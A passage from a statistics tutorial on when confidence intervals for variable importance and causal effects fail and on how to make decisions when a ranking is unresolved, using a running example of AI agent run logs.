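The intervals can be too narrow when the product of the two nuisance models' errors is not small compared with the standard error, which can happen when the outcome depends on many variables. *Perturbed Double Machine Learning* (Zheng, Bonvini and Guo, 2026) simulated 1,000 observations with 500 control variables and raised the number of relevant controls from 5 to 100. The standard errors stayed accurate, but the bias grew rapidly. With 100 relevant controls, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 71.4% of samples.

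Their remedy starts from the fact that the models are wrong largely because of chance noise in the training data. Anyone who knew this noise could subtract it and learn the true functions. Nobody knows it, but a computer can draw artificial noise many times, and one of the draws may come close to the real noise. The analyst therefore:

1. trains the two models and computes the estimate and its standard error as usual;
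2. draws artificial noise with the same variances and covariance as the residuals, subtracts it from the training data, and retrains both models;
3. computes a new estimate and puts an interval around it, using the original standard error;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 about 500 times;
5. discards the 5% of estimates furthest from the original one and reports the range that the remaining intervals cover together.

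Nobody can tell which draw came closest, so the final interval has to include nearly all of them. In the simulation where the usual intervals had 71.4% coverage, these had 96.4%. They were about 43% longer than intervals that could be built if the exact bias were known. Zheng and colleagues also re-analysed data on gun ownership and homicide in 195 large US counties. Their intervals were about 50% longer than the usual ones for most learners and two to six times as long for two neural networks. They prove coverage only for the lasso. For other learners, they offer simulations and an informal argument.

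An analyst can also test for this bias without retraining anything. If the feature model predicts that 50% of database migrations are long tasks, but the true share is 70%, the residuals for these migrations average 0.2 instead of zero. The chance deviations of two different migrations are unrelated, so the product of their residuals averages 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the model's squared error. With a correct model, the product would average zero. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019), in *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters*, average such products over pairs of observations, weighted by how similar the two are, and compare the result with the standard error.

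Liu and colleagues tried the test on functions chosen to be hard to learn. They estimated the feature's average leftover variance, E[V²], which is the denominator in the formula for an effect. None of the 100 nominal 90% intervals contained the true value, because the bias was 14 times the standard error. Even the coarsest version of the test detected a bias in nearly every sample. Subtracting the estimated bias raised coverage to 46% in one version of the method and to 90% in another. Liu and colleagues can't yet explain in theory why the second version performs well.

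The test can show that an interval is invalid but not that it is valid, because it finds only errors that similar runs share at the level of detail the analyst has chosen and misses finer ones. For an effect, the bias involves the errors of two models, so the part of the bias that the test misses could cancel the part it finds. A failed test then refutes the analyst's argument for the interval, but it shows that the interval itself is invalid only if such cancellation is implausible.

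This bias usually differs between variables, because each has its own feature model. If extra tools are assigned by coin toss, the estimate for extra tools has no such bias, while the estimate for long tasks may have a lot. The difference between the two estimates then contains all of the bias in the long-task estimate.

### Strongly correlated variables

For effects, a strong correlation between two features makes the intervals wide, as it should. For Shapley values it can make them too narrow. In his third simulation, Gnasso used the model f = 2X₁ + X₂ + X₃ with 500 observations and varied the correlation between X₁ and X₂:

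| Correlation | Coverage for X₁ | Coverage for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.9, increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 observations reduced coverage for X₁ from 76% to 46%. Gnasso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating how one variable varies once the other is almost fixed.

A simpler explanation fits the numbers closely. At this correlation, X₁ earns a credit of 8.41 if it enters the model before X₂, but only 0.76 if it enters after. The method averages over 30 random orders, and X₁ might come before X₂ in 12 of them or in 18 instead of 15. If all observations in a fold share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, this error doesn't average out however many observations there are. With three folds, it adds a spread of about 0.40 to the estimate at any sample size. The last two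 columns below are calculated on that assumption:

| Observations | Average standard error | Actual spread | Coverage | Expected spread | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 62% | 0.45 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 46% | 0.43 | 51% |

Gnasso found that using more than 30 orders makes no material difference, but he tested this on independent variables, for which the order hardly matters. If the orders are the cause, the analyst can fix the problem with little extra work by drawing new orders for every observation, or by pairing each order with its reverse so that each variable comes before the other exactly half the time.

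The error lowers one variable's estimate and raises the other's, so the error in their difference is about twice as large. The true values are 4.59 for X₁ and 4.02 for X₂, but the choice of orders alone would put X₂ ahead of X₁ in about a quarter of analyses. The estimates were also wrong in opposite directions in a simulation where the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between X₁ and X₂. One was 0.11 too low and the other 0.09 too high, and coverage fell to 80% and 88%.

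Gnasso's advice to report one importance for a group of strongly correlated variables works whatever the cause, because the two variables' combined importance is 8.6 in either order. To check whether a dataset has this problem, an analyst can repeat the entire estimation on resampled data and compare the spread of the results with the reported standard error.

### Poor common support

LaLonde's job-training data combine participants in a US programme for disadvantaged workers with people from a general population survey, 2,675 in all. Few people in the survey resemble the participants. Karim used eight methods to estimate the average effect of training on yearly earnings for this combined group:

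| Method | How it fits the nuisance models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment | On all the data | −$819 |
| Inverse weighting | On all the data | −$14,629 |
| AIPW | On all the data | −$833 |
| TMLE | On all the data | −$1,254 |
| AIPW (double machine learning) | Cross-fitting | −$1,284 |
| TMLE | Cross-fitting | −$5,186 |
| AIPW | Cross-fitting, with separate folds for the two models | −$881 |
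| TMLE | Cross-fitting, with separate folds for the two models | −$5,644 |

The most extreme estimates, −$819 and −$14,629, come from the two methods that rely on a single nuisance model. The other six methods are equivalent in large samples, but their estimates still range from −$833 to −$5,644. The 95% interval from double machine learning runs from −$2,278 to −$291, so a reader would conclude that training lowered earnings. The cross-fitted TMLE estimate is almost eight standard errors from the centre of that interval. The actual coverage is unknown because nobody knows the true effect for this combined group, but an interval that narrow is hard to believe.

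The standard error can be too small because the sample is missing the cases that would reveal the uncertainty. Suppose 500 of the agent team's 2,500 runs are quick look-ups, of which only 1 in 1,000 has a long task, while half of the other runs have long tasks. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 look-ups has a long task. In that case, the AIPW estimate for look-ups relies entirely on the outcome model's extrapolation, and the reported standard error for the average effect would be about 1.2 points. Over repeated samples, the estimates would have a spread of about 9 points, because any look-up with a long task gets a weight of 1,000.

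Capping the weights prevents such jumps but adds bias. In one of Karim's analyses, 2,093 of the 2,675 estimated probabilities of training hit the cap. It is worth checking the distribution of these probabilities and comparing the AIPW and TMLE estimates. A large gap between the estimates suggests a problem, but agreement is only weak evidence that there is none.

Karim then kept only people with an estimated probability between 5% and 95%. This left 423 people, or 16%, and the estimate became $484, with an interval from −$1,229 to $2,196. With limits of 10% and 90%, 300 people remained and the estimate was −$27. These intervals are more believable, but they apply only to people who could plausibly have been in either group. They also don't account for the uncertainty in deciding whom to keep.

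Poor support usually affects one feature and not another, so the error it causes doesn't cancel when one effect is subtracted from the other. Restricting the sample separately for each feature creates another problem, because the ranking then compares effects from different runs. The analyst should compare two features on the runs that have common support for both.

### The random split and the seed

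Two analysts with the same data and code can get different estimates, partly because the data are split into folds at random. Williams and Schuler (2026) point out in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* that some learners, such as random forests and neural networks, also use random numbers.

Random splitting often adds little variation to the estimate. Karim estimated how much inserting a heart catheter changed the 30-day mortality of 5,735 critically ill patients, using 100 random splits. Double machine learning gave increases of 3.8 to 4.7 percentage points, with a median of 4.3. The standard deviation across splits was about a seventh of the standard error, and including it widens an interval by only about 1%. But in the LaLonde data, the cross-fitted TMLE estimate ranged from −$3,641 to −$5,384 across eight seeds.

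Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, found published data in economics where the random split determines whether an effect is statistically significant. The split can also change which variables are selected. Using data on 390 candidates in Sierra Leone's parliamentary elections, they let cross-validation choose how many of 48 characteristics a lasso should use to predict party officials' support. The two most common numbers were 14 and zero, each chosen in more than 20% of the random splits. The economists who collected the data had guarded against this by keeping only the characteristics that the lasso selected in more than half of 400 splits.

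The greater danger is that an analyst chooses the seed after seeing the results. Suppose the standard deviation across splits is 30% of the standard error. Reporting the most favourable of 20 seeds then shifts the estimate by about 0.56 standard errors on average, which is enough to make a result 1.5 standard errors from zero look "significant".

The median rule for repeated splits goes back to *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), an early version of the paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues. That version also offers a mean, but an unusual split affects the median less. The analyst should fix the number of splits in advance. In the catheter data, the running median for double machine learning stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its final value from the seventh split onwards.

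Ritzwoller and Romano replace a fixed number of splits with a stopping rule. The analyst chooses a tolerance and keeps averaging over new splits until a second analyst's average would probably fall within that tolerance of the first. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across splits, and the team wants two such averages to differ by more than 0.1 points at most 5% of the time, each average needs (1.96 × √2 × 0.3/0.1)² ≈ 70 splits.

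Williams and Schuler apply a similar rule one step earlier. They train the nuisance models on many random subsamples, average each observation's predictions over the models that didn't train on it, and add subsamples until the final estimate is stable enough. In their experiments, this method reached the target stability, but using more folds or averaging over 80 seeds did not.

None of these methods guarantees better coverage. Karim cites one simulation study in which the median rule made several intervals wider than necessary, and another in which it lowered coverage.

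To rank variables, the analyst should use the same folds for all of them, so that their estimates share some of the error from the split. To compare two variables, it is then better to compute the difference between their estimated contributions in each split and take the median of those differences than to subtract one variable's median from the other's.

### Combining and calibrating the models

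Stacking reduces dependence on any one learner. The analyst trains several learners, records their predictions for data they weren't trained on, and finds the weighted combination that predicts best. Karim tested stacking with five learners, from a simple average to a random forest, on a benchmark with real background variables for 747 infants and 50 sets of simulated outcomes.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
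|---|---|---|
| AIPW without cross-fitting | 90% | 1.04 |
| TMLE without cross-fitting | 93% | 1.04 |
| AIPW with cross-fitting (double machine learning) | 99% | 1.34 |
| TMLE with cross-fitting | 99% | 1.33 |

Double machine learning with stacked learners can work well on fewer than 1,000 observations, and in this simulation the intervals were, if anything, too wide. This is possibly because the target was the average effect among these 747 infants, whereas the standard error also allows for random variation in which infants are sampled. Small simulations can also be misleading. Cross-fitting seemed to improve the coverage of AIPW by 27.5 percentage points after the first ten sets of outcomes, but the gain was 9 points over all 50.

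Calibration corrects a more specific fault, predicted probabilities that are too high or too low on average. A feature model is calibrated if 10% of the runs to which it assigns a 10% chance of a long task really have one. If the true share is 20%, AIPW gives each of those runs with a long task a weight of 10 when it should be 5. The analyst can check for this by grouping runs by predicted probability and comparing the predictions with the observed shares, and can correct it by replacing each prediction with the share observed for similar predictions in other data. Calibration can't correct for differences between runs that the model misses. Suppose a group is half migrations and half look-ups, with true shares of 35% and 5%. If the model predicts 20% for every run, its predictions are calibrated for the group but wrong for both kinds of task.

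### Many runs of the same task

The ordinary standard error requires independent observations, which agent evaluations rarely provide. For instance, the thousands of runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied came from only 500 tasks, and an agent tends to fail a hard task every time.

The remedy is a clustered standard error. Let φᵢ = VᵢUᵢ/E[V²] be the influence value of run i, before dividing by n. The analyst adds up the influence values within each task, squares the totals, and only then adds up across tasks:

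standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over tasks (Σ of φᵢ within the task)² )

If each task has only one run, this is the ordinary formula. If each task has m runs whose influence values have a correlation of r, the standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)r) times the ordinary one.

Suppose the agent team's 2,500 runs are ten runs each of 250 tasks, and r is 0.2 for task length. The standard error for long tasks is then 1.5 × √2.8 = 2.5 points. The original interval, calculated with 1.5, covers the true value only about 76% of the time.

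If a coin toss decides in each run whether the agent gets extra tools, V is unrelated between runs of the same task. The influence values for extra tools are then uncorrelated, however similar the outcomes are, and the standard error stays at 1.3. Repeated tasks therefore increase the standard error for features that belong to the task, but not for those that vary from run to run. The team had resolved only one pair, long tasks and extra tools. With the clustered standard error, the interval for their difference is −0.5 to 10.5 instead of 1.1 to 8.9, so that pair is unresolved too.

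To compare two variables' contributions, the analyst subtracts one variable's influence values from the other's for each run, then adds up the differences by task. If both variables describe the task, this accounts for any error they share. The clustered formula needs a fairly large number of tasks, because with only ten or twenty, the standard error it gives also tends to be too small.

All runs of a task should also go in the same fold. Otherwise a flexible model can identify a task from its text and predict the length of a held-out run perfectly. The run's V is then zero, and the run contributes nothing. The software splits observations at random by default, but users can supply their own folds, as *DoubleML* (2021) explains for the R version.

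### Variables with no importance

If a variable adds nothing to the best possible prediction, the best models with and without it make identical predictions. The difference between their squared errors is then zero for every run, and so is the variance that the standard error is meant to estimate. Only the error in the two fitted models remains. The theory treats this error as negligible, and it need not follow a normal distribution.

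Intervals can also fail for variables with a small but real importance. If the analyst of a simple linear model squares the estimated effect to get the importance, and uses the usual approximate standard error for a square, coverage depends on how large the true effect is:

| True effect, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval for its square |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
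| 3 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |

The estimated effect of ambiguous instructions is about three standard errors, which is in the range where the interval is somewhat too narrow. In this simple case, squaring the two ends of the effect's own interval avoids the problem. If that interval includes zero, the new interval starts at zero.

Gnasso acknowledges the problem when a variable's true contribution is zero. In his simulations, a test at the 5% level wrongly found importance in 5% of samples, which is the intended rate, but the intervals' coverage for unused variables ranged from 83% to 100% across settings. Some of that variation is noise, since each setting had at most 100 datasets.

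A more general remedy, from *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, is to measure the accuracy of the two models on separate halves of the data. Their chance errors then no longer cancel, so the variance can't collapse as long as the remaining variables predict something. But this makes the intervals much wider. For ambiguous instructions, the standard error of the importance would rise from about 0.26 to about 1.0 percentage points.

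The variance collapses for each weak variable individually, but this affects a ranking only at the bottom. In a comparison between a useless variable and an important one, the important one contributes enough variance for the normal approximation to work. Between two useless variables, the variance of the difference also collapses, so an interval that excludes zero may not be evidence of a real difference. It is safer to list such variables together, without an order.

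## Should a decision wait until the order is settled?

Suppose the agent team's intervals pass every check but still don't settle whether long tasks or ambiguous instructions should rank higher. The team still has to decide what to publish and which feature to fix first. Statisticians who study league tables would advise against presenting the two features as first and second. Many health economists and decision theorists would advise fixing the one with the larger estimate, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Both recommendations can be right, because publishing a wrong ranking has different consequences from fixing the wrong feature first.

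### The case against publishing an order

*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined public rankings of schools, health authorities and surgeons. One analysis used the exam results of 21,654 students at 325 British schools and colleges. Even after adjustment for the students' earlier results, the data didn't separate the two institutions in about two-thirds of the possible pairs.

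Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conclude that such rankings can be used for screening, to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study, but not as definitive judgments. They think official support for league tables of results is misplaced, even when the tables are adjusted, and want a warning on any that governments still publish. Reading too much into the ranks is unfair to institutions. It also misleads people about change, because a school that came last partly by bad luck will probably rise the next year whatever it does. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, call institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" and warn that comparisons may unjustifiably penalise or credit small institutions.

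Heart surgeons in New York State faced such a ranking. In December 1990 the *New York Times* ranked hospitals by deaths after coronary bypass surgery. Another newspaper, *Newsday*, sought the death rates of individual surgeons under freedom-of-information law, and these came out the following year. The tables named surgeons who had done more than 200 operations in one hospital. One stated aim was to help patients make better decisions about referrals, so a surgeon ranked low could lose patients as well as reputation.

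The state adjusted each surgeon's death rate for how ill the patients were, dividing it by the rate expected for such patients and multiplying the result by the state average, 2.99%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter re-analysed 17 of the 87 surgeons in the table for 1990 to 1992. The surgeon ranked last among the 17 had lost 13 of 222 patients, which gave an adjusted rate of 5.45%. The 95% interval ran from 2.90% to 9.32%, so it included the state average. Two surgeons with better ranks had intervals entirely above the average. Only five of the 17 clearly belonged in the upper or the lower half.

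In one year, 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the full list to the other. Critics blamed the risk adjustment, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter consider such movement inevitable when the people in a ranking perform about equally well. The ranking may also have changed the data. The share of patients with reported congestive heart failure, which raises a surgeon's expected death rate, rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

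### The case for choosing anyway

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argues that a health service choosing between treatments should compare only their mean net benefits, the average gains after subtracting costs, whether or not the difference is significant. A health service that waits for significance keeps using the treatment that looks worse, which leaves patients or taxpayers worse off. In Claxton's view, the uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more information.

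Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, judges a decision rule by its regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse option times the loss from that choice. In one invented example, patients with a deadly cancer live for one year on the standard treatment. A new treatment gives them either four months or five years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it:

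- Wrongly adopting it costs 8 months of life, so the regret is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 months.
- Wrongly rejecting it costs 48 months, so the regret is 0.20 × 48 = 9.6 months.

The test guards most strictly against the smaller loss. Swapping the two error rates would cut the largest regret from 9.6 months to 2.4.

Manski also compares two rules for a trial with 145 patients per treatment, where each patient either recovers or doesn't. The maximum regret is 1 percentage point when choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate, and 5 points when switching to a new treatment only after a statistically significant result. Manski (2019) concludes in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* that decision theory should replace hypothesis testing for such choices.

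The same comparison works for the agent team. Suppose users currently clarify ambiguous instructions, and would switch to splitting long tasks only if the data resolved the order in favour of long tasks. With a standard error of 1.95 points for the difference, users who follow this rule can lose an average of 2.0 points per run. This happens when the true difference is about 3.2 points, which is large enough to matter but usually too small for the data to resolve. If users always fixed the feature with the larger estimate, they would lose an average of at most 0.33 points per run.

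### What a ranking is for

Inference and decision theory are less opposed than they may seem. In *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) point out that a hypothesis test is itself a decision rule within the theory that Abraham Wald set out in 1950. Its loss function counts errors regardless of their size, so ranking two features wrongly incurs the same loss whether they differ by 0.1 points or by 5. Critics can still object that this loss function doesn't suit a particular problem, and Armstrong and colleagues take no strong stance on that.

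Waiting until the order is settled doesn't make sense when choosing a repair, because fixing the slightly less harmful of two features does almost no damage. It makes more sense before publishing a statement. If a report states that long tasks matter more than ambiguous instructions, readers will rely on that for purposes the team can't foresee, and a wrong order makes the statement false even when the true difference is small.

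If the team treats all differences as equally plausible before seeing the data (a flat prior), there is a 22% chance that the order is wrong and ambiguous instructions have the larger effect. Stating the order then makes sense only if stating a false order is less than about 3.5 times as bad as leaving out a true one. The usual standard, a 95% interval that excludes zero, corresponds to treating a false order as 39 times as bad. That may be reasonable for a league table that names surgeons, but it would be too strict for choosing which of two prompts to rewrite.

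Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, finds error rates useful for evaluating statistical procedures but would base decisions on costs and benefits in dollars, lives or some other external unit. Choosing an option also doesn't require believing that it is the best one. Similarly, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that a decision maker need not accept one hypothesis and reject the rest when the evidence is consistent with several.

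The people who act on data are often not the people who analyse them, and Manski notes that planners usually see only the inferences that researchers report. Planners can't see the uncertainty if a report gives only ranks, or the 1.5 points they need for a choice if it says only "unresolved". Deely and Smith (1998), in *Quantitative Refinements for Comparisons of Institutional Performance*, responded to Goldstein and Spiegelhalter by defining two ranking criteria for decision makers who have to use league tables.

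### Which feature to fix

Suppose a user is about to start a run with a long task and ambiguous instructions, and has time either to split the task or to clarify the instructions, but not both. The two fixes take equal effort, and each would remove the whole effect of the problem it addresses. Assume that the effects are the same in such runs as in all others, and that the estimates are unbiased and approximately normal.

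With a flat prior, the true difference has a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.95. The probability that long tasks have the larger effect is therefore Φ(1.5/1.95) = 0.78, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Splitting the task is the wrong choice with probability 0.22. In those cases, ambiguous instructions are worse by only about 1.1 points on average, because large differences in that direction are unlikely. The expected loss compared with perfect knowledge is 0.22 × 1.1, or about 0.25 points. For an estimated difference d with standard error s, the general formula is

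expected loss = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], with z = d/s,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

| Choice | Chance that it is the wrong one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Split the long task | 22% | 0.25 points |
| Clarify the instructions | 78% | 1.75 points |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 1.00 point |

A coin toss might seem the fair response to an unresolved order, but it has four times the expected loss of splitting the task.

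### When more data are worth buying

Over 100,000 runs with both features, a loss of 0.25 points adds up to about 250 failures. If each failure costs $20, a study that settled the order beyond doubt would be worth about $4,900. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, call this the expected value of perfect information, which is the most a decision maker should pay for any study of the question.

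They add that costing less than this maximum is necessary for a study to be worthwhile, but not sufficient, because a real study provides only part of the information. Its value comes from the chance that its results will change the choice. Suppose the team can collect more logs for 50 cents per run:

| Extra runs | Reduction in expected loss | Value over 100,000 runs | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
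| 2,500 | 0.10 points | $1,900 | $1,250 | $700 |
| 7,500 | 0.17 points | $3,500 | $3,750 | −$300 |
| 22,500 | 0.22 points | $4,400 | $11,250 | −$6,900 |

The team should double its data, although this most likely wouldn't settle the order. It shouldn't buy 7,500 runs, even though they cost less than $4,900. Reaching 33,000 runs, which would give an 80% chance of resolving a true difference of 1.5 points, would cost about $15,000, three times what knowing the order for certain is worth.

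Claxton and colleagues apply this reasoning to a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The trial ran for only 24 weeks, so a health service had to decide without knowing how long the effect would last. They separate the question of whether to adopt the drug on the present evidence from the question of whether to pay for more evidence. They also calculate the value of information for each input to the model, which shows where better estimates would help most. The agent team could do the same before collecting more logs of one feature.

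If users fix nothing until a study is complete, each affected run in the meantime is about 6 percentage points more likely to fail than it needs to be. Even a free study with a perfect answer would be worth waiting for only if fewer than about 4% of the affected runs took place before it ended.

Users can instead start splitting long tasks now while the team keeps collecting data. But if they split every long task, new logs will contain no long tasks to learn from. Leaving a small random share of long tasks unsplit would solve this and also remove the confounding in ordinary logs.

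Old data can also become irrelevant. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter point out that adjusted results for a sixth-form college (ages 16 to 18) describe students who entered at least three years before the applicants now reading them. Pooling several years makes the estimates more precise but relies on even older data. An agent can change much faster than a school, so a team that pools logs until the order is settled may get a precise ranking for a version that nobody uses any more.

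### When the smaller effect is the better one to fix

The choice can change if the fixes have different costs. At $20 per failure, removing the effect of a long task is worth $1.20 per run and removing the effect of ambiguous instructions is worth $0.90. Suppose splitting a task takes 80 cents' worth of a user's time, while clarifying the instructions takes 20 cents:

| Fix | Expected saving | Cost | Net benefit |
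|---|---|---|---|
| Split the long task | $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| Clarify the instructions | $0.90 | $0.20 | $0.70 |

Clarifying the instructions is now the better choice. Splitting the task costs 60 cents more, so it would have to prevent at least 3.0 points more failure to be worth it, and there is a 78% chance that the true difference is smaller than that. The team can therefore be 78% sure that users should clarify the instructions first, even though it can also be 78% sure that long tasks do more harm.

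A feature with a large contribution may also be hard to change. If users can split only half of their long tasks, because the rest are single jobs, a policy of splitting prevents about 3.0 points of failure per affected run. If they can clarify 90% of ambiguous instructions, a policy of clarifying prevents about 4.1 points. The relevant estimand for a decision is the effect of the policy, and ranking the features by policy effect can give a different order from ranking them by their own effects.

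For example, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite a study of schools in which verbal reasoning scores at age 11 correlated at about 0.7 with exam results at 16. Such measures are the best predictors of later achievement, but a secondary school can't change what its pupils knew when they arrived. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter add that even if a school is responsible for its poor results, money might do more good in a school that is short of resources.

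### The winner's curse

The team may also want to tell users how much improvement to expect. The estimate for the top-ranked feature tends to be too high, because random error that raises a feature's estimate also helps it rank first. Economists call this the winner's curse.

If both true effects were 5.0 points, the larger estimate would average 5.0 + 1.95 × 0.40 = 5.8 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the team reports whichever is larger. This overestimate grows with the number of features compared. If ten features all had true effects of 5.0, and their estimates were independent with standard errors of 1.5, the largest estimate would average 7.3. Its ordinary 95% interval would contain 5.0 in only 78% of samples.

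Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of this error and connect them to regret. Suppose the true effects are 5.5 and 4.5. Over repeated samples:

- The larger estimate averages 5.88.
- The true effect of the feature with the larger estimate averages 5.20, because it is sometimes the wrong feature.
- The truly larger effect is 5.50.

On average, the winning estimate exceeds the chosen feature's true effect by 0.68 points and the best feature's true effect by 0.38. The difference, 0.30 points, is the regret, which is the average benefit lost by not choosing the best feature. A team that forecasts the benefit of its chosen fix should correct for the 0.68-point overestimate.

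Berman and colleagues simulated several corrections and found that none was best for every purpose. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for choosing an option with low regret. To predict how well the winner will do, they recommend cross-fitting when the options are similar and no correction when the differences are large. Corrections also add variance, which may leave a decision maker unable to tell whether a new option beats the current one.

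### Correcting the winner's estimate

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) constructs intervals that account for the selection. The conditional interval contains the true effect in 95% of the samples in which the same option wins. In the agent data, long tasks could come first only if their estimate exceeded about 4.3 points, given the rest of the data. Their estimate was 6.0, so the interval includes every true effect for which 6.0 would not be an extreme result from a normal distribution cut off below 4.3.

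The interval then runs from about 0.6 to 8.9 points, compared with 3.1 to 8.9 before. The lower end drops because a small true effect is hard to rule out once we know that the feature won. If the true effect were 1 point, the estimate would rarely exceed 4.3, but when it did, it would also exceed 6.0 about 3% of the time. The corresponding point estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, is 5.6.

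Conditional intervals can become extremely wide when two options nearly tie, so Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also offer a hybrid interval, which stays within a simultaneous interval for all the options at a higher confidence level. For the agent team, the hybrid interval is about 1.6 to 9.0 points. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, hybrid intervals were more stable than those from resampling methods but wider than necessary.

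*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes two other approaches. One starts from simultaneous intervals and concentrates their precision on the winner. The paper's own method does this, and also gives fairly tight intervals for options that nearly won. The other adds randomness to the selection, for example by choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its effect on the rest. This makes the estimate easier to correct, but the choice gets worse because it uses less information.

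Shrinkage takes a different route and moves every estimate towards the average, with the least precise ones moving furthest:

shrunken estimate = average + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (estimate − average)

Here s is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Suppose earlier studies of many features suggest an average effect of 3.0 points and a τ of 2.0. If we ignore the small correlation between the estimates, the estimated effect of long tasks shrinks from 6.0 to 4.9 points, and that of ambiguous instructions from 4.5 to 4.0. The probability that long tasks have the larger effect falls from 0.78 to 0.71.

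Shrinkage can change which feature comes first, unlike a correction applied only to the winner. A rare feature with an estimate of 10 points and a standard error of 4 would shrink to 4.4, below the 4.9 for long tasks. If the assumed average and spread are roughly right, long tasks have the higher expected effect. Someone who wants the best expected result should therefore compare shrunken estimates whenever the standard errors differ a lot. The risk is that a feature whose true effect is exceptional will look ordinary. Research on shrinkage continues, for example in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026).

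Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate but ranks less certain. If it multiplies the gap between two equally precise estimates by 0.64, it multiplies the standard deviation of the difference by √0.64 = 0.8, so the gap becomes smaller relative to its uncertainty. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied shrinkage to the estimates for the 17 surgeons, only one interval excluded the state average, down from three.

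### When a false order does the most harm

Putting two similar options in the wrong order does little harm if the decision maker loses only the difference between them. It does more harm when a cut-off lets a tiny difference decide who gets everything and who gets nothing. Foley and Goldstein (2012), in *Measuring success*, report that league tables help determine which schools and hospitals count as "failing". Chandra and Xie warn that resources may go to a hospital whose top rank is unstable. If only the first-ranked hospital receives money, an equally good one may get nothing because a few more of its patients died by chance. Choosing the hospital with the best estimate may still maximise the expected benefit to patients.

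A cut-off can also keep a ranking error from being corrected. If the agent team funds work only on the top-ranked feature, it may stop studying the others and never discover that one of them mattered more.

A wrong choice also causes more failures the longer it stays in place. Over 100,000 affected runs, a permanent commitment to splitting long tasks has an expected loss of about 250 failures. If the team can learn the true order after 10,000 runs and switch without penalty, the expected loss is only about 25. Irreversible choices therefore justify collecting more data beforehand, but they don't always justify waiting, since 10,000 runs without any fix would add about 600 failures.

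The team has less control over how others use the ranking after publication. A later author may cite it without its interval and write that long tasks are "the leading cause of agent failure", stating as fact an order that has a probability of 0.78. A reader with different repair costs can't redo the calculation from that sentence. If an argument relies on three independent orders, each with a probability of 0.78, the chance that all three are right is 47%.
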